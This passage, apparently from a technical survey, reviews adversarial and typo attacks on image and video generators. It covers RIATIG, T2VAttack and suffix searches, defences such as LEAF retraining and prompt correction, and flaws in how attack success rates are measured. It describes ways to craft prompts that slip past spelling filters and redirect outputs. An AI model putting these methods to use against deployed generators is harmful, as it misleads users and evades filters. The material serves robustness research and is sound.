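Two of the five operations replace a letter, so replacements make up 40% of the random typos, and insertions, deletions and swaps 20% each. This mixture is fairly close to that of the 196,000 real errors described earlier, 39% of which were replacements. Dhakal and colleagues also found that replacement was the most common error. A sample of 783 typists replaced 1.65% of characters, left out 0.80% and added 0.67%, including the errors they later corrected. The slowest typists replaced 3.72% and the fastest 0.84%, so the mixture depends on who is typing.

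The choice of letters is less realistic. Only the keyboard operation favours neighbouring keys, while the others pick any letter of the alphabet. The program is also as likely to change the first letter of a word as any other, although people probably get first letters right more often.

Which words get the typos may matter more. Five of the twelve words in the dog sentence are "a", "with", "on" or "the", which hardly affect the picture. If the program picks every word equally often, 42% of its typos fall on those five words. If real slips are equally likely at every letter, only 27% of them would, so real slips would damage important words more often than the simulated ones do.

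All of this is easy to change because the method works with any random source of typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* presents a program that simulates typos based on keyboard layouts and has so far been used to test 18 language models. Another option is to sample real typos from a corpus such as the GitHub Typo Corpus, which the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists.

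### How often a prompt contains a typo

The dog sentence has 52 characters, so it would contain about 0.6 errors on average if people left 1.17% of characters wrong, as Dhakal and colleagues' volunteers did. People make more mistakes on phones. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, by Palin, Feit and colleagues, found that 37,370 volunteers left 2.3% uncorrected. On the same measure, that would be about 1.2 errors in the dog sentence, so misspelling one word in ten is a reasonable imitation of phone typing.

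If errors were spread evenly at the lower rate, 46% of sentences like this one would contain at least one error. With three typos in ten doing harm, roughly one ordinary prompt in seven would give detectably worse pictures. The real share is probably lower for people typing at a desk, because errors cluster among careless typists and some errors, such as a missing capital, make no difference to CLIP.

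Real prompts are also longer than the dog sentence. The 1.8 million different prompts in *DiffusionDB* (2022) average 30.7 tokens, according to *Collaborative Generative AI* (2023), which is about two and a half times its length. A longer prompt has more room for typos, but random changes did less harm to long prompts in Du and colleagues' tests. Counting the misspellings in DiffusionDB would show how common they are in practice, but no such count seems to be available.

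### Tests on more and newer generators

Few measurements from 2025 or 2026 seem to isolate the effect of ordinary typos in picture descriptions. *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* (2025) gives separate scores for at least 30 misspelt versions of one prompt, "a photo of sks dog" ("sks" is a placeholder). The scores vary a lot even when only "dog" is misspelt. In one set, "dag" has a score of 0.0135 and "gdo" has 0.0347. But a single prompt can't show how often typos change pictures in general.

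*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) covers more prompts and generators but doesn't isolate typos. It tests eight generators with a mixture of changes, made by programs and language models, that are meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. The average CLIP similarity between image and description fell from 33.44 to 32.58 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 33.64 to 32.27 for Playground 2.5, the largest fall. It rose slightly for DALL-E 3, from 32.97 to 33.16.

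The benchmark also gives each generator a robustness score:

robustness = (1 − |original score − changed score| / original score) × 100%

All eight generators scored between 93% and 95%. DALL-E 3 scored 94.42% even though its average changed by less than 1%, so the benchmark presumably applies the formula to each description and then averages the results. The formula counts every difference in score as a loss, even an improvement, and two pictures from the same prompt also get different scores if their seeds differ. Some of the missing 5% to 7% may therefore be due to the seeds. Running each unchanged description twice with different seeds would show how much.

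An older and larger benchmark has a similar problem. In *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested 27 generators with 23 kinds of text change, from keyboard errors to paraphrases. They scored each picture by its similarity to the original caption and added up the averages for all 23. A generator that follows captions well will therefore rank high even if typos hurt it as much as they hurt the others.

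Mixing typos with paraphrases may also hide the typos' effect. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (2022) tested models on matching pictures with captions and found that keyboard errors and replaced characters consistently did a lot of harm, while extra punctuation and a more formal style did little. If image generators behave similarly, an average over all kinds of change will underestimate the damage from typos.

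*Imag-Eval* (2026) tests typos separately, but only in words that the generator has to write in the picture. The generators made larger lettering errors when the requested text contained typos, and in 30% of cases they introduced different misspellings from the ones in the prompt. Correcting a typo is a mistake here because the user asked for that exact text, whereas a user who types "bll" in a description wants the generator to read it as "ball".

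## Spelling correction, sturdier text encoders and newer generators

The simplest way to make a generator draw a ball for "bll" is to correct the prompt before the generator receives it. Researchers have also retrained the text encoder to tolerate misspellings, and some newer generators use language models that might handle them better. All three should help with ordinary typos, but they do less against real words in the wrong place.

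### Correcting the prompt

*ProTIP* compares three free correction programs, Autocorrect, Pyspellchecker and Gramformer. Each program corrected randomly misspelt prompts before the generator drew them, and the researchers then estimated the share of harmless typos as before. Correction made the generator more robust, and Autocorrect worked best across 36 prompts.

Pyspellchecker looks for known words within one or two edits of an unknown one and picks the most common, ignoring the rest of the sentence. The known words one edit away from "bll" include "ball", "bell", "bill", "bull" and "all". "All" is by far the most common, so a program that went by frequency alone would change "a red bll" to "a red all" in the prompt about the dog. Gramformer works on whole sentences and could use the word "dog" to infer "ball", but it didn't rank first.

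The ranking applies to random typos, but an attacker who knows which corrector a service uses can look for misspellings that the corrector turns into the wrong word. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, earlier work on language models showed that attackers can easily break typo correctors.

Liu and colleagues considered a similar defence against their own attack, RIATIG. They suggested a filter that removes extra spaces and wrong words, and tested the idea with Grammarly. One in five of their prompts got past it, including "a fruit stand display with bananas and starlit skies", which has no misspellings. They explain that a rule-based tool doesn't check what a sentence means.

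Grammarly caught the other 80%, but correcting those prompts might not change the pictures. "A colck is flying in the blue phoebe" would become "a clock is flying in the blue phoebe", and the generator would probably still draw a clock, since the word is now in the prompt. The correction would only expose "clock" to a keyword detector or a careless reader who had missed "colck". Liu and colleagues report how many prompts passed the check, but not what the generators drew from corrected ones.

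Spelling correction doesn't catch a real word in the wrong place, as in "A cannon rests stoically pepperoni the historic battleground." A grammar checker might flag "pepperoni" where a preposition belongs, but it wouldn't flag starlit skies beside bananas. A filter that rejected strange combinations would also reject many legitimate requests, such as the one Liu and colleagues use to illustrate DALL-E 2, a bowl of soup that is also a portal to another dimension.

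A corrector can also spoil a good prompt, because a program that replaces every word missing from its list can't tell a mistake from a rare name. If "Deere" isn't on the list, the program might change it to "deer", and somebody who wanted a John Deere tractor could get an animal. Deliberate spellings have the same problem. People who have trained a generator on pictures of their own dog may call the dog "sks" in prompts, which is one letter away from "sky". Lettering for a shop sign should also stay as the user typed it.

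*ProTIP*'s ranking doesn't reflect this drawback, because the researchers corrected only misspelt captions, and most of those probably described everyday scenes without names. A spelling corrector could skip capitalised words and quoted text, although many people type names in lower case. It could also suggest corrections and let the user decide.

### When one letter makes another word

Some typos produce real words, as when "ball" becomes "bell", and a spelling checker that flags only unknown words will miss them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found more examples when they let an attacker change any two characters in COCO captions. "Bear" became "beer", "stop" became "shop", "bananas" became "bandanas" and "wave" became "pave". Stable Diffusion 1.5 correctly drew what the new words described.

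Abad Rocamora and colleagues took their rule against new English words from a 2024 paper by Chanakya, Harsha and Singh. They say the paper found that changing one character can turn one word into another, making the generator draw a different object.

The printed procedure differs slightly from the rule. It counts the English words before and after an edit, using a standard word list, and accepts the edit only if the number falls. It rejects changing "bear" to "beer" because the number stays the same. But it would accept deleting the first space in "a round table", which leaves two words instead of three, even though this creates a new word, "around". An edit can also pass because the new word isn't on the list, as happened when one attack changed "grass" to "grads".

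Most of the remaining edits produce non-words, which a spelling checker could also find. Retraining the encoder under this rule therefore covers much the same errors as correcting the prompt, and neither helps a user who types "beer" for "bear".

### Training the encoder on harmful typos

Abad Rocamora and colleagues call their training method LEAF. It trains a copy of the text encoder to give a misspelt text the embedding that the original encoder gave the correct one. For training texts S₁ to Sₙ, the objective is

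minimise, over θ, Σᵢ max ‖f₀(Sᵢ) − f_θ(S′)‖²
where the maximum is over all S′ with d(Sᵢ, S′) ≤ k and no new English word

Here f₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, f_θ is the copy, and d is the edit distance. The maximum means that the copy should learn from the most harmful misspelling of each text.

Like Struppek and colleagues' repair for look-alike characters, LEAF's encoder can replace the old one without changing the rest of the generator. Struppek and colleagues trained on five characters chosen in advance, whereas LEAF searches for a harmful edit to each text during training.

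Finding the worst edit exactly would take too long, so LEAF approximates it in two steps:

1. Choose 50 random positions in the text, including the gaps between characters. Put a space at each position in turn, and keep the position where this moves the embedding furthest.
2. Try 50 random characters at that position, and keep the one that moves the embedding furthest.

The program undoes any edit that breaks the rule about new words. The red-ball sentence has 42 characters and 43 gaps, counting both ends, so it has 85 possible positions for an edit. LEAF tries 100 variants of every text, whatever its length, which makes it easy to process many texts at once.

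An older attack called Charmer checks every position. Its faster version took 15.2 seconds for 128 texts, while LEAF took 3.2 seconds with 50 candidates per step. LEAF was about five times faster at that setting, though the paper calls it an order of magnitude faster. Encoders trained with the two attacks were almost equally robust.

The main experiments used 80,000 samples from DataComp, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. Training made 30 passes over them in batches of 128, with at most one edit to each text. Swapping two letters counts as two edits, so the encoder never saw a typo like "rde" in training.

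### Sorting news under attack

The paper's most prominent result comes from AG-News, a collection of news texts on four subjects. CLIP matches each text to the closest of four pictures, one for each subject. The attacker may change one character, this time without the rule about new words. LEAF raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 63.3% (63.2% in the detailed table).

These figures are for a version of CLIP whose image encoder was already robust to small changes in pixels. With the ordinary image encoder, retraining raised accuracy under attack from 44.7% to 60.1% and lowered accuracy on unchanged texts only from 74.4% to 73.9%. Changing one character still lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points after retraining, compared with 30 before.

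About half of the improvement came without any search for harmful typos. Accuracy under attack rose by 9.9 points when the program tried one random character at one random position, and by 18.7 points when it tried 50 candidates at each step.

The rule about new words also helped CLIP keep its ability to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. Without the rule, accuracy under attack reached 66.3%, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. With the rule, ImageNet accuracy fell only to 72.6%.

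To find out why, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the text embeddings of ten kinds of object. Stronger training without the rule moved these embeddings closer together. This would make sense if the encoder was learning to treat pairs such as "bear" and "beer" as the same word.

### Pictures from the retrained encoder

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the retrained encoders in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The rule about new words applied again. The table gives the CLIP similarity between the original COCO caption and the picture, multiplied by 100.

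| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, retrained | SDXL, original | SDXL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

Retraining lowered scores on correct prompts by only half a point for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a tenth of a point for SDXL. Changing two characters lowered SDXL's score by 7.3 points with the original encoders and by 4.7 with the retrained ones, so retraining prevented about a third of the drop.

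The results were weaker on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. With one changed character, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 30.37 with the retrained encoder and 30.72 with the original. The retrained encoder also scored lower without the typo, and the typo reduced its score slightly less. It scored higher on a second measure, the similarity between the generated picture and the original photograph, with 67.54 against 66.43.

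The embeddings improved much more than the pictures. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a correct caption and the same caption with one character changed rose from 0.56 to 0.87, closing 70% of the gap to a perfect match. The damage to the picture score shrank by only about a quarter.

A likely reason is that LEAF trains CLIP's single embedding of the text, while Stable Diffusion uses the encoder's output at all 77 positions. Training on the full output might protect the pictures better, but it would be harder because the outputs for the correct and misspelt texts often don't line up. A misspelt word usually breaks into more tokens, which shifts every later word.

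In the printed examples, with two characters changed in each caption, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a footballer for a caption about a grizzly bear and a lizard for one about a woman on skis. With the retrained encoder, the pictures stayed closer to the captions' subjects.

Few people would make these typos by accident. The attacked bear caption, for example, contains "griezly" and "g?rass". The results don't show how many ordinary typos the new encoder repairs, but *ProTIP*'s method could measure this.

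LEAF doesn't cover attacks that add or replace whole words, and it might make gradient-based searches for attacking prompts more effective. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used PEZ's gradient-based optimisation method to recover captions from their text embeddings. It recovered 34.4% of the words with Stable Diffusion 1.5's original text encoder and 46.4% with the retrained one. They present this increase as an advantage because it makes the encoder easier to interpret.

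### Language models as text encoders

Many newer generators no longer rely on a single CLIP encoder. SDXL has two CLIP encoders. Imagen uses T5, a Google language model trained only on text, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 combines T5 with two CLIP encoders. HunyuanVideo, a video generator by Tencent, uses a version of Llama.

A large language model may cope better with typos than CLIP because it has learned from far more text, including plenty of misspelt text, and has more layers in which to put a broken word back together. But it may still often fail to do so, as Llama2-7B did when Kaplan and colleagues gave it typos.

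T5 also makes some targeted attacks harder because it has no matching picture encoder. An attacker can't use it alone to compare a prompt with a picture, as Zhang, Wang and Liu did with CLIP. The attacker would have to either search with a separate CLIP model and hope the prompt still works on the generator, or generate pictures and score those.

A second CLIP encoder seems to add little protection against misspellings. On COCO, changing two characters lowered the score by 8.5 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 7.3 for SDXL, both with their original encoders. On Flickr30k, both lost about 5.6 points. SDXL's two encoders split text the same way, so both receive the same fragments of a misspelt word. In *ProTIP*'s tests with random typos, SDXL Turbo was also about as robust as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

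For still pictures, the evidence on T5 is only suggestive. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large did well in a 2025 benchmark, but that test mixed typos with other changes. In Liu and colleagues' older experiments, macaronic words worked less often on Imagen than on DALL-E 2, but T5 gave no protection against RIATIG's own prompts.

### One extra word in a video prompt

Tests on video generators allow a more direct comparison of encoders. *T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) attacked four generators: ModelScope, which uses CLIP; CogVideoX and Open-Sora, which use T5; and HunyuanVideo. These are also diffusion models, but they produce a series of frames instead of one picture. All the videos were two seconds long.

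The researchers developed two untargeted black-box attacks. The first uses deletion to rank the words in a prompt by importance, as Gao and colleagues did, and replaces up to three important words with close synonyms from WordNet. The second tries 64 random words at the beginning of the prompt and keeps the one that does the most damage. A variation on the second attack also misspells the added word, trying 16 random changes.

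For comparison, they adapted the five-character attack by Zhuang and colleagues to each generator's text encoder. The table shows how much each attack lowered the match between the video and the original prompt, as measured by ViCLIP, a version of CLIP for video. Scores are scaled so that a cosine similarity of 0.364 equals 100.

| Generator | Encoder | Original score | Drop: five characters | Drop: synonyms | Drop: one added word | Drop: added word, misspelt |
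|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 81.1 | 3.3 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 19.8 |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 79.8 | 2.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 17.5 |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 80.1 | 2.4 | 25.6 | 30.1 | 19.7 |
| HunyuanVideo | Llama | 83.0 | 0.8 | 24.2 | 21.4 | 15.9 |

These are average drops in a score, so they don't show what share of the attacks made a video unusable. Adding one word to the front of a prompt lowered ModelScope's score by 25.1 points, more than the 21.8 points lost by removing the prompt's most important word.

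T5 gave no clear protection against changed or added words. Open-Sora, which uses T5, had the largest drop in the table. HunyuanVideo had the smallest drop under every attack, but for synonyms its drop was only 0.2 points smaller than ModelScope's. The four generators also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the encoder.

The five-character attack had little effect on any of them. It lowered ModelScope's score by 4%, whereas the best version of the attack lowered Stable Diffusion 1.4's by 27% in the original experiment. ModelScope also uses CLIP, so a language-model encoder can't be the only reason the attack was weaker.

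Li and colleagues found that, on ModelScope, the five characters moved the text embedding about as far as one added word did, but this distance had almost no correlation with the damage to the video. That may be a problem for LEAF, which uses this kind of distance to choose the typos it trains on. The comparison favours the new attacks, because they choose words by the same ViCLIP score used to measure their success.

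Few readers would miss the added word in "pomelo a cat eating food out of a bowl", although the researchers describe their changes as imperceptible. The word names a fruit, and nouns were more common among the most effective added words than in the vocabulary as a whole. Some of these failures therefore resemble the earlier attacks in which Stable Diffusion received two subjects and drew only one.

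Some of the synonyms also change the meaning. "Ailurus", which replaced "panda", is the genus of the red panda, a different animal. Other replacements are just odd, such as "lam to conjoin" for "running to join".

A smaller change is better evidence of a fault in the generator. CogVideoX left out the panda when "drinking" became "drink" in the prompt "a panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris". Anyone might make this slip, and a spelling checker wouldn't find it because "drink" is a real word.

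Misspelling the added word, as in "dIffsuer" for "diffuser", removed between a fifth and a third of its effect. Perhaps the encoders still recognised most of these words. If so, an encoder that handles typos better will also respond more strongly to an attacker's misspelt words. But nonsense at the start of a prompt might do some harm on its own, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers never misspelt the prompt's own words, so they didn't test how T5 or Llama would handle "bll" for "ball".

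The same methods can reduce movement in a generated video. Li and colleagues scored movement by estimating how far things shift from one frame to the next. Adding one word to the prompt lowered this score from 67.9 to 5.5 on Open-Sora and from 72.1 to 42.2 on HunyuanVideo.

### Rewriting the prompt first

Some services have a language model rewrite the prompt, usually as a longer description, before passing it to the generator. This should correct typos better than a word list does. The model can use the words "dog" and "grass" in the prompt to correct "bll" to "ball", and it might change "grizzly beer" to "grizzly bear". It can also recognize many names, so it is less likely to turn "Deere" into "deer".

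Rewriting should also make attacks less predictable, because the language model may replace the five tokens an attacker spent hours choosing for a text encoder. Any search would then have to include the rewriting step.

But a language model might also make an attack work better. If a prompt about something else ends in "deere", the model could take that word as a request for a tractor and describe one in detail. It could also delete an unusual word that the user chose on purpose.

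In tests by Li and colleagues, one added word lowered HunyuanVideo's match with the prompt by 21.4 points and its movement score by 29.9, despite the model's rewriting step. Their claim that this step effectively neutralises added words is therefore too strong.

Rewriting may still have weakened the attack. An added word reduced movement more than synonyms did on the other three generators, but less on HunyuanVideo. Running the same prompts with and without rewriting would show how much of this difference comes from rewriting.

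OpenAI's DALL-E 3 also uses a language model to rewrite prompts. That might explain why suffixes made for Stable Diffusion failed on it in Shahgir and colleagues' tests, and why its average score didn't fall in the 2025 benchmark. But suffixes made for one version of Stable Diffusion also failed on another, with no rewriting involved.

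## What the success rates measure and why they disagree

Liu and colleagues report that RIATIG succeeded in all ten attacks on DALL-E 2. When Zhang, Wang and Liu ran it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, it succeeded in 4.6% of cases by replacing words and 2.9% by adding them. Both results may be correct, because the papers set different tasks and count successes differently. The other success rates in this field are just as hard to compare.

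| Attack | Goal | Access | Permitted change | Generator | Judge | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIATIG, by Liu and colleagues | Chosen picture | Black-box | Any word misspelt or replaced | DALL-E 2 | ViLT ranks 100 captions | 10 prompts | 10 of 10 |
| RIATIG, rerun by Zhang, Wang and Liu | Chosen object | Black-box | Nouns fixed, or five words added | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP classifier, one hit in ten pictures | 1,000 pairs | 4.6% or 2.9% |
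| Zhang, Wang and Liu | Chosen object | Grey-box | Nouns fixed, or five words added | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP classifier, one hit in ten pictures | 1,000 pairs | 44.8% or 35.1% |
| Shahgir and colleagues | One noun swapped for another | Grey-box | Five tokens added | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | InstructBLIP, three hits in five pictures | 100 pairs, ten attacks each | 26.4% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Any wrong picture | Grey-box | Five characters added | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP similarity | 20 prompts | Fall from 27.7 to 20.3 |
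| Gao and colleagues | Any wrong picture | Black-box | Typos, look-alikes or sound-alikes | Stable Diffusion | People counting correct pictures | 100 prompts per set | 70–86% |
| *ProTIP* | Share of random typos that do harm | Black-box | One word in ten misspelt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Statistical test on CLIP similarity | 36 prompts | 26–33% |

The definition of a trial also differs from row to row. Liu and colleagues count a single prompt as a trial; Zhang, Wang and Liu count a sentence and target with ten pictures; and Shahgir and colleagues count a suffix with five pictures.

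Sometimes the goal alone explains a large gap in success rates. ATM, the attack by Du and colleagues, scored 91.1% on short prompts when any loss of the subject counted as success, but at most 4.8% when it had to produce a chosen object. RIATIG was built to produce a chosen picture, so the difference between its two results needs another explanation.

### Ten successes in ten trials

Ten trials are very few. If an attack's true success rate is p, ten independent trials all succeed with probability p¹⁰. The usual 95% interval leaves out values of p that would make such a result less than 2.5% likely, so its lower end is

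0.025^(1/10) = 0.69

The result on DALL-E 2 is therefore compatible with any success rate from about 69% to 100%. Macaronic prompting succeeded nine times out of ten on the same generator, which is compatible with rates from 55% to nearly 100%. These results don't show which of the two attacks works more often. Even if the true rates were 90% and 70%, a test would need about 60 trials of each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

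RIATIG's larger test on DALL-E mini, with 45 successes in 50, narrows the interval to between 78% and 97%. This is good evidence that the attack works by the paper's own criteria, although DALL-E mini isn't a diffusion model.

However, chance can't explain the disagreement. The lower end of the interval for DALL-E 2 is still 15 times the best rate in the rerun, which was 4.6%. An attack with that success rate would have about a four in a hundred trillion chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

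The interval is valid only if failed searches stay in the count. RIATIG saves only prompts that pass its thresholds for picture and wording, and Liu and colleagues don't say what they did if a search saved nothing. If they moved on to another target, their rate measures success among the prompts the search returned, not among all attempts. Their comparison of word sources suggests that this isn't the main explanation. They used the same ten starting sentences and targets for each source, and with WordNet only four attacks on DALL-E mini passed R-1, so they evidently counted unsuccessful attacks.

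### What the rank among 100 captions rewards

A random ranking would pass R-3, the top-three test, only 3% of the time, so ten passes out of ten mean that the pictures were related to their targets. It is harder to tell how similar a picture had to be to its target to pass.

Suppose that one caption in a hundred mentions a clock. The generator draws a clock and gets everything else wrong, and the judge can't choose between the captions that mention one. The number of rival clock captions among the 99 wrong ones varies, and on average the true caption ranks first with probability

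(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (100 × 0.01) = 0.63

The correct caption ranks in the top three about 98% of the time. If only one caption in a thousand mentions a clock, the picture passes even R-1 in 95% of cases. These shares are invented, but they show why a perfect R-3 score doesn't require a picture to match its caption in detail. The test would be much harder if the 99 wrong captions also came from pictures of clocks.

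The ranking can also count a picture as a success when it shows the right scene without the target object. For a picture of a tower without a clock, the caption "a clock that is on the side of a tower" might well rank first, because few of the other captions will mention a tower. Zhang, Wang and Liu's classifier checks for the target object, so it should reject that picture.

### One hit in ten pictures

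The rerun's figures confirm that acc-10 means at least one hit among ten pictures. If all ten pictures had to show the target, acc-10 could never be higher than acc-5, but it is higher in nearly every row. A majority rule doesn't fit either. If 4.6% of RIATIG's pairs had shown the target in at least half of their pictures, at least 2.3% of all pictures would have shown it, but the reported average is 1.3%.

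This makes the disagreement larger, because Zhang, Wang and Liu give every pair ten chances, whereas a single picture may decide a trial in the original test. RIATIG's success rate per picture in the rerun is only 1.3% for replaced words and 0.8% for added ones.

The gap between acc-10 and the average also shows how an attack's successes are distributed. With replaced words, Zhang, Wang and Liu's own attack produced the target in 25.7% of all pictures. If every pair had the same chance and the seeds were independent, the share of pairs with at least one hit in ten would be

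1 − (1 − 0.257)¹⁰ = 0.95

The observed share is 0.448, less than half of that, so the hits must be concentrated in some of the pairs. Among pairs with at least one hit, the average rate per picture is 0.257/0.448, or about 57%.

The successful pairs also differ from one another. If each had a 57% chance of a hit per picture, nearly all of them would have a hit within the first five pictures, and acc-5 would be about 0.44. It is 0.400, so roughly one successful pair in ten had its first hit among the last five pictures. Some prompts probably produce the target nearly every time, while others produce it with only a few seeds.

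Acc-10 is a sensible measure for an attacker who can throw away bad pictures, but it is less useful for judging how firmly a prompt controls the generator, because a prompt that works once in ten pictures counts as much as one that works every time. With five added words, the attack's acc-10 is 35.1% and its average success rate is 17.9%. At most 30% of those pairs could have shown the target in six or more of ten pictures, since a higher share would raise the average above 17.9%.

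### Why RIATIG did so much worse in the rerun

The change of generator probably doesn't explain the gap by itself. RIATIG passed R-1 at least eight times out of ten on six generators of several designs, including one with a T5 text encoder. But none of them was Stable Diffusion, and neither paper runs the attack on both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion under the same rules, so the generator could still be the cause.

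The limits on what the attack may change look more important. In its original form, RIATIG can replace the whole starting sentence, as it seems to have done with the one about the double-decker bus. In the rerun, it must either keep the original sentence's nouns or keep the whole sentence and add five words. The words "cannon" and "battleground" would therefore stay in the prompt and make the generator less likely to draw a pizza.

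Success depends heavily on which changes an attack is allowed to make. Zhang, Wang and Liu's attack succeeded about a sixth as often in their tests when it could replace only prepositions. They never let it replace the nouns, so their tests don't show how much of RIATIG's loss comes from the fixed nouns.

These rules may also lower RIATIG's success rate more than a gradient search's, because RIATIG takes its replacement words from the neighbours of words in the target's caption. A COCO caption such as the one about the clock describes a whole scene, but a bare category such as "pizza" gives RIATIG only one useful word to start from.

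The ban on the target's ten nearest Word2vec neighbours also reduces the supply of candidate words. When Liu and colleagues compared word sources, they chose from the 30 nearest, so the ban could remove up to a third of the candidates, and probably the most helpful ones. When Shahgir and colleagues banned the target word, their search still found synonyms or other ways of splitting the word into tokens, but it could choose from the whole vocabulary. Neither paper runs RIATIG with and without the ban, which would show how much the ban affects its success rate.

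The two papers also use different judges, and the published figures aren't enough to apply one paper's judge to the other's pictures.

Finally, competitors ran the second test. They had no special reason to tune RIATIG and don't report how many prompts or rounds they gave it. The original settings require 300 pictures per attack before the first round of selection, or 300,000 for 1,000 pairs, and the rerun covers two kinds of change. The competitors may understandably have shortened the search, which would put a method that learns only from pictures at a disadvantage.

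In the rerun's tests on styles, RIATIG reached an acc-10 of 24.5% by replacing words, compared with 29.8% for the new attack and 17.5% for the unchanged sentences. It did only about as well as ATM, an adapted untargeted attack, which reached 26.2%. RIATIG's search may have been too short, or the rules may have prevented it from using what it normally relies on.

Four sets of runs would separate most of these causes. They would test RIATIG on the open copy of DALL-E 2 and on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using both RIATIG's original rules and the stricter ones on each model. Both judges could then score the same pictures. Both teams have published their code, so somebody else could do this.

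### CLIP as guide and judge

When an attack uses CLIP both to choose its words and to count its successes, the same CLIP mistake can affect both steps and raise the measured success rate. For example, if CLIP partly confuses pelicans with toucans, that could explain both why Zhang, Wang and Liu's search for a toucan selected "pelican" and why their classifier labeled the picture a toucan.

The classifier rarely labels an unrelated picture, such as one of a cannon or a lipstick, as the target. It did so for only 0.1% of the pictures generated from the unchanged sentences. That rate is weak evidence of how often it mislabels near misses, which the search is more likely to produce.

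The problem may be greater when the search uses the generated pictures. Gao and colleagues' program tries five misspellings of a word and keeps the one that seems to do the most damage. If all five were equally harmless and their scores differed only by chance, the lowest score would on average be 1.16 standard errors below the true value. Scoring the chosen misspelling on new pictures would remove this error, but not a consistent mistake by CLIP. To avoid overfitting, Gao and colleagues scored the results with another version of CLIP. That version, made for larger pictures, is closely related to the one that guided the attack, so the two probably share many mistakes.

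Shahgir and colleagues checked their automatic judges against people. Three volunteers looked at 200 pictures and could tick the original sentence, the target sentence, both or neither. The researchers took the majority answer as correct and asked how often each model agreed on whether the attack had succeeded:

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 86% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83% |
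| CLIP | 70% |
| CLIP for larger pictures | 68% |

The figures for CLIP are inflated because the researchers chose its thresholds to give the best results on these same answers. Even 70% agreement may be worse than it sounds. If about a quarter of the sampled pictures were successes, roughly the attack's overall rate, a judge that always answered "failed" would agree with people about 75% of the time.

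InstructBLIP is clearly better, but an error rate of 14% still matters when successes are rare. If it erred equally often in both directions, a reported rate of 26% per picture would correspond to a true rate of only 17%:

(0.26 − 0.14) / (0.86 − 0.14) = 0.17

Counting three hits in five reduces the effect of isolated errors, though not of mistakes that recur in all five pictures.

People don't agree perfectly either. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 between pairs of volunteers. Some pictures are borderline, such as a forest with both a backpack and the cabin that was supposed to replace it.

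### What a fall of four points means

Several untargeted results are falls in CLIP similarity rather than success rates. Zhuang and colleagues' clean pictures averaged 27.7 with a standard deviation of 2.2, so a fall of four points is nearly two standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one clean picture in 30 would score that low without any attack, so such a score is weak evidence that a single picture was damaged. An average fall of four points is much stronger evidence that something has changed, but we can't tell from it what a viewer would notice.

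Suppose correct pictures score 27.6 and unrelated ones score 15. An average drop of 4.4 points could then mean that about a third of the pictures lost their subject, or that all of them became somewhat worse.

Gao and colleagues report both the fall in CLIP similarity and the share of attacks that people judged successful for 24 combinations of prompt set, kind of error and version of the search (four sets, three kinds and two versions). The correlation between the two measures is only about 0.1. On the ChatGPT prompts, sound-alikes lowered the similarity score by 1.5 points in one version of the search, and people judged 80% of the attacks successful. On DiffusionDB, typos lowered it by 6.5 points in the other version, and people judged 77% successful.

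Within each set of prompts, larger falls in CLIP similarity tend to go with more successes. On DiffusionDB, the fall ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 points and the human success rate from 70% to 77%. CLIP similarity seems usable for comparing attacks on the same prompts, but it can't be converted into a success rate that holds for other prompts.

### What a fair test would report

A fair comparison would fix the starting sentences and targets in advance and count every attempt, including searches that return nothing. Testers would run each attack under its own rules and under a common set, and report how many pictures it used. After the search, they would generate new pictures with new seeds and publish the number of hits for every prompt. Readers could then work out the chance of at least one hit in ten pictures and the chance that the next picture is a hit.

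A confidence interval for a success rate would have to account for repeated sentences and targets. Zhang, Wang and Liu's 1,000 pairs combine 100 sentences with ten targets, so one easy target affects 100 pairs, and the full set provides less information than 1,000 unrelated trials. Most attack papers leave out a margin of error, but *ProTIP* includes one in its verdict on each prompt.

Controls matter as much as the number of trials. For targeted attacks, prompting with the unchanged sentence shows how often the target appears by accident, prompting with random words shows what the search adds, and prompting with the plain target word shows how much of the effect comes from naming the object. For typos, the useful control is the original prompt with different seeds.

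A model that played no part in the search should judge the pictures, and people should check a sample of its judgments without knowing which prompt produced which picture. They should answer separately whether the target is there and whether the original subject is gone. Shahgir and colleagues already use tick boxes for this, and just 200 pictures were enough to show that CLIP would have been a poor judge of the attack.
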